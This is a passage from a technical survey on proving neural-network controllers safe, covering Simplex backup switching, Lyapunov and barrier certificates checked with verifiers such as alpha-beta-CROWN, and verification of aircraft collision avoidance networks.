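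### Handing control back to a retrained network

Auto GCAS returns control after a few seconds, but in the traditional Simplex design the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. A rover whose backup only brakes would then never reach its destination. Phan and colleagues built a version for neural networks, the Neural Simplex Architecture, that retrains the network while the backup is in control and then returns control to it.

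If the network regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action, the system could switch rapidly between the two controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out machinery. Phan and colleagues tried two stricter rules. For an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin, they simulated the network for a number of steps and returned control only if it would not trigger another switch. For a rover crossing a field of obstacles, they returned control once the rover was far enough from the switching boundary. The number of steps or distance they chose made little difference.

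While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions that the system doesn't carry out. A simulator predicts each action's result. An action that would leave the recoverable region receives a large penalty, and any other action receives the normal reward for the task. The network could instead learn by copying the backup, but Phan and colleagues warn that it might then be as cautious as the backup.

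They found that retraining was more stable when they gradually replaced the examples from the network's original training. Adding random variation to the network's proposals and collecting examples while the network was in control also helped, because both made the data more varied. They report that retraining can make the network safer without a large loss of performance.

Even after retraining, there is no proof that interventions will stop, so the decision module has to stay on. The network can still change safely during operation, because the safety proof covers only the backup controller.

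### Enlarging the region with proofs on demand

A Simplex system often switches to its backup when it doesn't need to, partly because a simple backup can't rescue the system from every state that a better controller could handle. Having more manoeuvres to choose from helps. The F-16's related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a system with several can wait until the last remaining one is about to become impossible.

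The proof also causes unnecessary switches. Verifiers round sets of reachable states outwards, so they may fail to prove that the backup is safe in states where it is. The decision module has to treat those states as unrecoverable.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by enlarging the proved region while the system runs. When the main controller proposes an action that leads outside the region, a program tries to prove that the backup would be safe from there. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the new states to the region and allows the action. If it fails, the program can look for a *patch*, a short series of commands that leads back into the region. If that fails too, the backup takes over.

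In the paper's example, a number x must stay between −3 and 8. It goes up by 2 or down by 1 at each step, and the main controller tries to keep it high. The initial proof covers only the range from −1 to 2.

1. At 2, the main controller proposes going up to 4. A new proof shows that the backup would bring x back down from there, so the region now extends to 4.
2. The main controller then proposes going up to 6. The proof fails, because from 6 the backup would let x keep rising past 8.
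3. The program finds a patch: two "down" commands lead from 6 to 4. It adds the patch to the backup, and the region now extends to 6.
4. Another patch extends it to 8, the highest value the rule allows.

The guarantee still holds after each extension, because the program adds states only after proving that the backup controller, with any patches, either returns the system from those states to the known region or keeps it safe in a new one.

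Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on two connected water tanks. With a main controller that always let in a lot of water, the program soon had nothing left to prove, but the backup kept taking over because the tanks would otherwise have overflowed. A larger region removes only the unnecessary switches to the backup.

They also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The backup steered to the middle of the road and stopped. The first lap required many new proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. The program could also try to prove a wider patch of states safe at once. The following results are for 15,000 control steps, or 7.5 laps, without any region proved in advance:

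| Width of the added patch of states | Times the backup took over | Successful extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

Wider patches required fewer proofs, but a larger share of the proof attempts failed. The backup took over more than twice as often at the largest width as at the smallest, though still in fewer than 2% of the steps. Maderbacher and colleagues don't report a run with a fixed region for comparison, so it is unclear how many switches to the backup the extensions prevented or how much faster the car went.

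On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute. Each later proof took less than a second, and the routine check of whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds. A vehicle that can't wait for a proof can use the backup and add the new states later. Finding patches is much slower. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend finding patches in a simulator before deployment.

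The simulated car could change speed instantly, so its backup didn't have to allow for braking distance. A model of a real car would have to include braking distance, which would make the proofs harder and the recoverable region smaller.

This supports the idea that a larger proved region can make Simplex less restrictive. If the main controller settles into a repeating pattern inside the enlarged region, the backup may never take over again. But the decision module still has to check every step, because the proofs cover the backup's behavior, not the main controller's, which could change.

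### When there is no exact model

All these methods need a model that predicts what the backup would do. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method for cases where the model is incomplete or missing. The method also has no ready-made backup, so alongside its task policy the agent learns a backup policy that tries only to avoid violations.

Like the earlier probabilistic shields, this one limits the risk of each action, but it calculates that risk assuming the agent follows the learned backup afterwards. The limits for all steps add up to no more than the total permitted risk, which prevents repeated risks from accumulating beyond that total, as they can under a fixed threshold. With a total of 0.01 and 100 steps, for example, each step could have a limit of 0.0001.

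An equal division is often too cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also tried a running budget. After each step, they subtracted only the risk of an immediate violation and carried the rest of the budget forward.

If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If they aren't, the agent can estimate them from experience, but it needs a lot of data. The number of visits that the proof requires for each combination of state and action grows with

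> (H/ε)² · |S|

where H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε is the permitted error in the risk estimate and |S| is the number of states. Halving the permitted error quadruples the data. For a horizon of 10 steps and an error of 0.001, the first factor alone is 100 million. The agent can also learn the risk directly without building a model, but then the proof applies only once learning has converged.

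The proofs also assume that the effects of a dangerous action appear within a known number of steps. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop before a wall, since it will soon crash. The backup must also be safe enough in the starting states, and a newly initialised policy might not be.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the version of RECREG with known probabilities to ProbShield, which divides a risk budget among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four test environments, scoring 26.3 against 19.0 in one of them. Each method fell short of the required safety level in one environment, RECREG by 0.9 percentage points and ProbShield by 0.5. Goodall and Belardinelli attributed these shortfalls to measurement error.

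Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version with neural networks on *Seaquest*, the submarine game from the water-tank experiments. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than agents trained with competing methods and rarely broke the rules. Unlike the earlier *Seaquest* shield, which took its data directly from the simulator, their agent predicted danger with a learned model, so its guarantee holds only if that model is accurate enough.

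## Neural controllers proved stable within a region

If engineers can prove that the main controller alone keeps the system in a safe region, the decision module of a Simplex system doesn't need to switch to the backup controller there. The most direct proofs of this kind are for controllers that bring a system to a target state and hold it there, such as balancing a pole or keeping a drone hovering. These proofs rely on a Lyapunov function, which control engineers used long before neural networks.

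### Why the system stays in the region

Let the target be the state x = 0, and let f(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x when the policy π chooses the action. A *Lyapunov function* V gives every state a number such that

1. V(0) = 0,
2. V(x) > 0 in every other state, and
3. V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) in every state except 0.

V behaves like the energy of a marble in a bowl, where the marble loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. For many controllers, condition 3 holds only in some area around the target. The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the system converges to the target, and the aim is to certify as much of it as possible.

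Take a system whose state is a single number and whose controller is already part of the rule

> next x = 0.9x + 0.1x³

and let V = x². V falls whenever the next x is smaller in size than x, which requires 0.9 + 0.1x² < 1. This is true for every nonzero x between −1 and 1. From 0.9, the system moves to 0.883, 0.863 and 0.841, and it keeps approaching 0. From 1.1, it moves to 1.123 and then further and further away.

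Here a smaller V always means a smaller |x|, so the system can't leave the range in which V falls. A system with two or more state variables sometimes can. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and a verifier might check condition 3 on a box of angles and speeds. If the pendulum is near the edge of the box and swinging fast, V can fall even though the next angle is outside the box, where the verifier hasn't checked condition 3. The second car in front of the wall failed in the same way, because a certified decision took it out of the certified region.

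Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, avoid this problem by using only part of the box. Let X be the box on which the verifier has confirmed condition 3. Draw a larger box around it that contains every state the system can reach from X in one step, and let c* be the lowest value of V in the ring between the two boxes. Choose a number c between 0 and c*, and let R be the set of states in X where V is below c. Then:

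1. From any state in R except the target, V falls, so V is below c in the next state too.
2. The next state is in the larger box, because that box contains everything within one step of X.
3. It can't be in the ring, because V is at least c* there.
4. So it is in X with V below c, which means it is in R.

R is therefore forward invariant. Because V is continuous and keeps falling, the system also converges to the target. A *sublevel set* is the set of states where V is below a fixed level. Nearly all certified regions of this kind are sublevel sets or parts of them.

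R can be much smaller than X. In one experiment, a controller balanced a pendulum upright, and X was a square that extended 12 units from the target in both angle and speed. With the best type of network, R had an average area of 132, less than a quarter of X's area of 576. V also decreases in the rest of X, but a run that starts there might leave X. For a run that starts in R, a shield that only kept the system in R would never intervene.

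### Training the controller and V together

There is no general recipe for finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system, so researchers train a second network to represent V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train both networks as follows:

1. The controller network learns to imitate a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the physics.
2. The network for V trains on this controller until it has a reasonable shape.
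3. Both networks train together. The loss is zero at a state if V falls there by a chosen margin, and it grows with the size of the violation. Every ten rounds, a search starts from random states and moves in whichever direction makes V(next x) − V(x) larger. Any state where V fails to fall is a *counterexample* and goes into the training data.
4. The verifier checks the whole box. If it doesn't certify the box, the counterexamples it finds go into the training data and step 3 starts again.

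The search in step 3 is fast but can miss violations, so only the verifier in step 4 can give a proof. The controllers in these experiments have only 177 parameters each.

Some network designs make the verifier's job easier. The best one for the pendulum, a *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network*, computes

> V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²

where G is a network that can change the distance between two states only by a factor between μ and ν. Since μ is positive, G never maps two different states to the same output, so V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Conditions 1 and 2 hold by construction, and the verifier only has to check condition 3. With this design, the pendulum controller passed on the first attempt in all five runs. The other neural designs needed between five and ten attempts on average.

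Counterexamples help only if the networks are already nearly right. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this on a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole by moving back and forth. The region of attraction they found took up less than 1% of the training domain, so random samples almost always fell outside it. They trained V to approximate a function described by Vladimir Zubov, which stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and rises to 1 at its boundary. The current estimate of this function shows roughly where the boundary is, so the program can pick training states from both sides. The program also enlarges the training domain to include the farthest states that successful simulated runs pass through.

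The full method produced a cartpole controller that could be proved stable in every run. Counterexample training without the first stage never did, and neither did both stages with random samples. With the first stage alone, all simulated runs reached the target, but a search found states where the Lyapunov function V did not decrease. These controllers may have been stable, but their Lyapunov functions could not be used to prove it.

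### How the verifier bounds and splits the domain

The verifier has to show that

> F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x)))

is positive throughout a region. F combines the controller, the physics and V, and α,β-CROWN can handle all three at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how. The program breaks F down into simple operations and encloses each nonlinear one between two straight lines. For example, if the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Working backwards from the output to the state, the program combines these lines into a single linear function that is never above F anywhere in the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, the program has certified the box.

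If the minimum isn't positive, the program splits the box in two, because the lines fit better on a smaller box. If the split separates the negative inputs of the ReLU unit from the positive ones, the unit is exactly linear on each side.

The effect appears in the cubic system even with cruder bounds that track only the lowest and highest possible values. For x between 0.5 and 0.9, V(x) is at least 0.25 and V(next x) is at most 0.78, so F is at least −0.53, which is too low to certify the range. For x between 0.5 and 0.51, V(next x) is at most 0.224, so F is at least 0.026 and the piece is certified. Forty pieces of this width are enough for the whole range.

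Splitting doesn't help at the target. On any piece that contains 0, the lowest V(x) is 0 and the highest V(next x) is above 0. Tighter bounds are also less effective there, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small area around the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish convergence to the exact target as a result. In the two-stage method, Li and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set and prove that the system enters it in finite time and stays there. This is enough for most purposes, such as keeping a pole upright.

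α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It splits each box along its longest side or along the side that affects the bound most. Before it starts bounding, it searches for a counterexample, since finding one would make the rest of the work pointless. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

The program accepts only boxes as input, while the region to certify usually has a curved edge. Requiring V to fall on the entire box often fails even when V is a valid certificate for a smaller region. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues instead have the program check that every state x in the box meets at least one of these conditions:

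- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region of interest.
- The next state is in the box, and V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

Here ρ is the level that defines the region, and κ is a small positive number that sets how fast V must fall. If the check succeeds, the part of the box where V is below ρ is forward invariant, and the system converges to the target from anywhere in it.

Because the verifier's bounds are differentiable, training can also use them directly to raise the *proved* minimum of F, instead of only fixing individual counterexamples. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, this *certified training* produced networks that were five times faster to verify.

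### How large the certified regions are

In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues compared the two-stage method with three earlier methods. The sizes in this table are averages, measured as areas or volumes in the space of all state variables:

| System | State variables | Best earlier region | Two-stage region | Evidence for the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | proof in 4 seconds |
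| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof in 4 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof in 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | counterexample search |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulated runs |

The earlier methods worked in discrete time steps, while the two-stage method worked in continuous time. Continuous time is harder to verify because the proof has to bound the slopes of V as well as its values. dReal, a general-purpose solver that many earlier papers used, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable systems and didn't return an answer for the cartpole.

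The largest ratios in the table lack a proof. The region for the planar drone is about 150,000 times larger than the best earlier one, but the evidence for it is a search that found no counterexample, which doesn't prove that none exists. For this drone, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that one sublevel set is forward invariant. It checked a very thin band around the edge of the set. The drone can't leave without crossing this band, and V falls everywhere in it, so the drone stays inside. The proof doesn't show that the drone reaches the target.

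For the 12-variable drone, longer searches often found counterexamples, even after extended training. Yet over a million simulated runs all converged. This is good evidence that the controller works, but it is not a proof that could replace the shield.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, completed proofs for systems with up to eight variables. They limited how steep their networks can be, which let them bound how quickly the slopes change as well. Their verifier uses these bounds to cover larger boxes at once. The proofs also allow for small disturbances:

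| System | State variables | Share of the domain certified | Share certified for LQR | Time to prove that V falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 72% | 23% | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 62% | 51% | 1.9 seconds |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 40% | 0.1% | 1.3 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | 5.4% | 0.2% | 13 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | not reported | not reported | 8 minutes |
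| Robot arm | 8 | not reported | not reported | 9.5 hours |

These are the times for the smallest networks they tested. Adding two layers to V increased the cartpole's time to 78 seconds.

The 13-second proof for a cartpole covers a region with a volume of about 0.5, while the two-stage method's 21-hour proof covers a region with a volume of 306. Wei and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on their own networks. The pendulum was the only system for which it completed the check that V falls, and on most of the others it failed with numerical errors. It had already verified a cartpole for Li and colleagues, so these failures may partly reflect how well each tool suits a particular setup.

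Both sets of results show how steeply the required computation rises with the number of state variables. Halving the width of every box along each variable turns one box into 4 for the pendulum and 256 for the arm. In the worst case, the number of boxes for n variables and a required precision δ grows as (1/δ)ⁿ if the verifier uses only a bound on how steep F can be. Also using the slope at the centre of each box halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential in n.

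On the smaller benchmarks, the choice of V can matter more than computing power. After certifying the initial box, Ledesma Martin and Pauli had the verifier check successive rings around it, without retraining the networks, until it could certify no more. For the pendulum, this increased the average certified area from 132 to 821, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic V. Training and verification took about four minutes in total. But for a car following a circular path, the quadratic V had the larger certified area after this expansion, at 56 compared with 24. In another pendulum test, with one run per setting, the largest area, 1,511, came from the network with the tightest limits on how much G can distort distances. Tight limits make the sublevel sets rounder, so they fill more of the box.

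A proof for more variables may also establish a weaker property. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a drone with ten state variables in under 11 minutes. They used *contraction*, the property that any two runs get closer together over time, instead of a Lyapunov function. Training ended with a proof that the drone's motion contracts throughout a large region, including positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction. The drone can then follow a planned path, because the plan is itself one of the runs.

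This region isn't forward invariant, however, and some simulated runs left it. They came back, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. It guarantees successful tracking only if the drone starts inside a tube of a certain width around the planned path, and the whole tube lies inside the region. The region allows roll and pitch angles of at most 22.5 degrees, which limits the width of the tube. By the paper's simplest estimate, a drone that is off only in position would have to start within about 6 centimetres of the path. The true limit may be larger but is difficult to compute. Outside those conditions, the drone still needs a runtime check.

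### A larger region can tolerate less disturbance

Suppose that wind or some other disturbance d affects the cubic system, so that

> next x = 0.9x + 0.1x³ + d

Is the set of states with |x| ≤ r still forward invariant? The worst case is a state at the edge, where x = r and d pushes outwards. Without the disturbance, the system would move inwards by

> r − (0.9r + 0.1r³) = 0.1r(1 − r²)

so the set remains invariant as long as d is no larger than this. For r = 0.9 the limit is 0.0171, and for r = 0.58 it is about 0.038, more than twice as much. At r = 1 the system tolerates no disturbance at all.

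With a constant push of 0.03, a run that starts at 0.9 climbs instead of falling. It passes 1 on the sixth step and never comes back. A run that starts at 0.58 settles near 0.34.

Shrinking the region raises the limit only until r is about 0.58, and at r = 0.3 the limit is down to 0.027. If the rule were next x = 0.9x, the limit would be 0.1r, which grows with the region. The cubic system has a trade-off because its pull towards the target weakens near 1 and −1. Controllers with limited power often have the same trade-off, since they have little power to spare far from the target.

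The tutorial's general condition has the same structure. Suppose that V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(d), where ψ(d) measures how much the disturbance can add to V. If ψ(d) never exceeds κρ, then from any state where V is at most ρ, the next value is at most

> (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ

so the system stays in the region, provided that the next state also lies in the box. A designer who extends the region into states where V falls more slowly has to use a smaller κ, which may reduce the permitted disturbance even though ρ is larger.

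The disturbances in the published proofs can be very small. Wei and colleagues allowed their 2-kilogram planar drone a sideways acceleration of 0.003 m/s², which corresponds to a force of 0.006 newtons, less than the weight of a one-gram object. The robot arm could withstand a vertical force of 0.025 newtons, the weight of about 2.5 grams. Wei and colleagues also simulated runs that started at the edge of the regions, but those simulations can't extend the proofs to ordinary gusts. If a disturbance never stops, the system can't settle exactly at the target, so these proofs guarantee only that it ends up within a known distance of the target.

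### What still needs a runtime check

The proof applies only to runs that start in the region, so the system must check that the starting state is in the box and that V is below the certified level there. It needs to do this only once per run, not at every step, and the check takes almost no time for networks as small as these.

The proof also assumes a limit on disturbances, and no analysis of the controller can show that the wind will stay within it. If engineers have good reason to trust the limit, they can leave the shield off. Otherwise, the system can keep computing V and raise an alarm when V increases by more than the limit allows. It then needs a verified backup controller, as a Simplex system does.

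Errors in the model count against the same limit. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's proof applies to a standard approximation of a pendulum that moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, and a real pendulum moves slightly differently. Wei and colleagues suggest treating such differences as a disturbance, but point out that the guarantee is then exactly as strong as the bound on the model's error, and that finding this bound is a separate problem. A later section covers rounding errors and other differences between the running system and the one in the proof.

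### Obstacles on the way to the target

Stability means that the system reaches the target, but not that it avoids obstacles on the way. Suppose the states between 0.3 and 0.4 in the cubic system are an obstacle. A run that starts at 0.9 converges to 0, and V falls at every step, as the Lyapunov proof guarantees. But the system never moves by more than 0.039 in one step, so it can't jump over an obstacle 0.1 wide and is certain to crash.

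The proof does rule out a collision if the certified region contains no part of the obstacle. Here that means choosing a sublevel set with |x| below 0.3. A system that starts in this set never leaves it, so it never reaches the obstacle. But the designer has to give up every starting state beyond 0.3, including those on the far side of the obstacle.

In two or more dimensions, a region can bend partly around an obstacle but can't surround it. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the level sets of these Lyapunov functions, which have the topology of a sphere. A single Lyapunov function therefore can't certify a robot that may approach its target from every side of a pillar.

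A *barrier function* addresses safety directly. It is a function h that is zero or positive in the permitted states and negative in the forbidden ones. In continuous time, the verifier checks that in every permitted state

> rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The system may approach the boundary, where h = 0, but it has to slow its approach as h gets smaller, and at the boundary h can no longer fall. So the permitted set is forward invariant. α,β-CROWN can check this condition on a box in much the same way as it checks that V falls. A barrier function doesn't show that the system ever reaches its target, so a robot that has to arrive safely needs both certificates, or a Lyapunov region that excludes every obstacle.

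## Aircraft collision avoidance networks checked by proof

A collision avoidance system only has to keep two aircraft apart while they are near each other. Lyapunov functions suit controllers that steer towards a target state, which this system doesn't have. If somebody has already proved a control envelope safe for this task, engineers can check whether a neural network stays inside it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked eight networks modelled on an aircraft collision avoidance system this way, and two passed.

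### From a table to a network

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that issue advisories to pilots, such as "climb" or "do not descend", in the last minute before a possible collision with another aircraft, the *intruder*. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the older system, TCAS, relies on many hand-written rules, which produced too many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew and were hard to change safely. ACAS X instead uses a table that scores every advisory in every state of an encounter, and it issues the advisory with the best score. The developers computed the scores by working backwards in time from a possible collision, with a large penalty for collisions and small ones for alerts.

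Such a table grows quickly with the number of state variables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table for drones takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after a 180-fold reduction, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. To save memory, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed training neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. In simulations, the networks performed as well as the table.

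Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, published simplified open-source versions that other researchers could study. Their VerticalCAS issues one advisory per second, based on five variables:

- the intruder's relative altitude,
- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft,
- the intruder's vertical speed,
- the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and
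- the previous advisory.

There are nine advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no alert. The others are "do not climb", "do not descend", "climb" and "descend" at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and four "strengthen" advisories, which require a faster response and a rate of at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. A separate network handles each previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer's nine networks reduced storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. The networks that Teuber and colleagues checked are larger, with six hidden layers of 45 units each.

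A disagreement with the table may be harmless, but simulations can't rule out a dangerous one. The outcome to exclude is a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

### A specification from a proved envelope

Early verification work on these networks checked properties that researchers picked by hand, for example that the network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, instead derives the property to check from a safety proof.

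The proof is in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that combine a computer's decisions with differential equations. A typical theorem has the form

> φ → [ (ctrl ; plant)* ] ψ

Here ctrl picks any action that the envelope allows, plant runs the physics until the next decision, and the star repeats both any number of times. By the theorem, if the starting condition φ holds, the safety condition ψ holds after every possible run. The number of repetitions is unlimited, so the guarantee has no time limit.

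Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a theorem like this for vertical collision avoidance. VerSAILLE needs two formulas from such a proof, an invariant that describes the states the theorem covers and a monitor formula that the program ModelPlex generates. A verifier then looks for a state in the invariant where the network's advisory violates the monitor formula. If there is none, every advisory the network issues is one that ctrl could have issued, so the theorem still holds when the network replaces ctrl. Teuber and colleagues make this precise with a program inside the logic that behaves exactly like the network. Only the proof in the logic deals with the differential equations, and only the verifier deals with the network's weights, so engineers only have to repeat the verifier's check after retraining.

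The envelope can be written as a formula with or without quantifiers (phrases such as "for all"). *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that a formula with quantifiers makes the ACAS X proof simpler but takes too long to evaluate on board an aircraft. An explicit formula without quantifiers can be evaluated directly, but transferring the proof to it originally took more than 200 proof commands, which the paper's method reduces to 16.

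### Thousands of queries instead of trillions

Aircraft accelerate, so the formulas contain squares and products, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. For instance, an aircraft that descends at v feet per second and levels off at 8 ft/s² loses v²/16 feet. A simple rule might require it to be at least that far above the intruder. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, for such conditions. It has four steps:

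1. Mosaic adds linear approximations. In the example, 156 feet is enough for any descent rate up to 50 feet per second, and 625 feet is enough up to 100.
2. It divides the inputs into tiles that don't overlap. For each tile, it combines all the forbidden outputs into a single query.
3. An existing verifier, nnenum, searches each tile. If it finds a violation, it returns the whole surrounding region in which the network is linear.
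4. A solver for exact arithmetic checks whether this region contains a violation of the original, nonlinear condition. If not, Mosaic discards the region.

An aircraft that descends at 40 feet per second from 120 feet above the intruder meets the rule, because it needs only 100 feet. The approximations in step 1 can't confirm this, so the verifier may report a false alarm, which the exact check in step 4 removes. This check is practical because the network is linear within the region, so the solver works with a few input variables instead of hundreds of network units. With the exact check, Mosaic is both sound and complete.

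The second step saves the most work. The aircraft conditions combine up to 112 elementary inequalities, and rewriting them as separate cases could produce 39 trillion queries for one of the networks. Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, because the verifier analyses each tile once instead of once for every forbidden output.

### Two networks passed and six failed

Teuber and colleagues checked the networks for an intruder in level flight. The check covered relative altitudes up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times between 6 and 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It ran on a laptop processor:

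| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 minutes | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 minutes | none | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 | 2 minutes |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 | 5 minutes |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 | 58 minutes |
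| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 | 22 minutes |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 | 83 minutes |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 | 32 minutes |

The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact check because the linear approximations alone produced false alarms. The table gives the number of linear pieces, which doesn't show how much of the state space is unsafe or how often an aircraft would be in one of these regions.

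In one published counterexample, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then reverses it to "strengthen descent to at least 1,500 feet per minute", and six seconds later the aircraft have a near mid-air collision. A calculation with round numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second, and the pilot responds at once with the minimum acceleration for this advisory, a third of g or 10.7 ft/s²:

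1. The aircraft keeps rising for 2.3 seconds and gains 29 feet.
2. It loses those 29 feet over the next 2.3 seconds. It is now back at its original altitude and descending at 25 feet per second.
3. In the remaining 1.3 seconds it descends another 33 feet.

Without the reversal, the aircraft would have climbed 150 feet in the same time. If the intruder is flying level 40 feet below the aircraft's original altitude, the reversal leaves 7 feet between them, while the climb would have left 190. For any level intruder between 133 feet below and 50 feet above the original altitude, the reversal causes a near mid-air collision that the climb would have avoided. A shield that enforced the monitor formula would block the reversal.

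### What the verdicts cover

The two "safe" verdicts don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, so a network that always output "clear of conflict" and never warned anyone would pass. The eight networks also don't include the one used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and that network issues the first alert in an encounter.

Both verdicts apply only to intruders in level flight. Teuber and colleagues searched part of the state space where intruders climb or descend, and found counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well. In one, the network advises "do not climb" and then advises climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

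A "safe" verdict also covers only the network for one previous advisory. Suppose the "do not climb" network issues an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The advisory satisfies the monitor formula, so the encounter stays in the invariant. But a second later the "descend" network selects the next advisory, and that network has counterexamples.

The theorem guarantees safety for unlimited time only if the system passes verification on the whole invariant, which here means for every previous advisory. The two safe networks could provide that guarantee by themselves only if they never issued an advisory that switched control to one of the other networks, and Teuber and colleagues don't report whether that holds. In level flight, a shield for the monitor formula could skip its check when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". It would have to keep checking after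 the other six advisories, and something else would have to catch missing alerts.

The "unsafe" verdicts may also be too pessimistic because VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant, including states that might never occur when the networks are in use. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to an earlier worst-case analysis in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. If the networks act well 40 seconds before a possible collision, the bad reversal at 6 seconds may never occur. However, an intruder can appear late or a pilot can react slowly, so it would be risky to dismiss these states without a proof that they are unreachable.

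### Following encounters forward

Julian and Kochenderfer did follow encounters from the start. They divided the state space into 653,600 cells and used a verifier to find every advisory that each of their smaller networks could issue in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. Starting from all cells 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, they computed second by second which cells the encounter could reach. At each step they added intruders arriving from above or below.

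No near mid-air collision was reachable when the countdown ended. But two aircraft flying the same way at the same speed may stay close horizontally, so a proof that stopped there would cover only a bounded time. Julian and Kochenderfer continued the analysis, and after another 29 seconds the set of reachable cells stopped changing. Every later step gives the same set, so the networks are safe for unlimited time under the assumed physics.

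This proof covers missing alerts because it includes "clear of conflict". But its basic version assumes that the pilot accelerates at no more than 3 ft/s² when there is no alert and follows each alert with an exact acceleration. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed deviations of up to 5 ft/s², the smallest vertical separation at the end of the countdown fell from 390 feet to 101 feet. At 6 ft/s², they could no longer prove safety. The proof also assumes that the intruder stays level, as the VerSAILLE analysis does.

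If a pilot might still be following an advisory from up to three seconds earlier, many near mid-air collisions became reachable because the networks kept reversing their advisories. A network might advise descending below an intruder while the pilot was still climbing, then advise climbing once the aircraft had passed above the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a runtime rule that blocks a second reversal. This rule is a small shield, and it has to stay on because the proof for slow pilots depends on it.

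The proof for HorizontalCAS, which issues turning advisories, left less room for error. It took 14.8 billion queries and held only if neither aircraft deviated from the assumed turn rates. Networks trained with a lower penalty for alerts tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often. The intruder also had to be slower than the pilot's own aircraft. At equal speeds, the method could not rule out the intruder chasing the other aircraft into a near mid-air collision.

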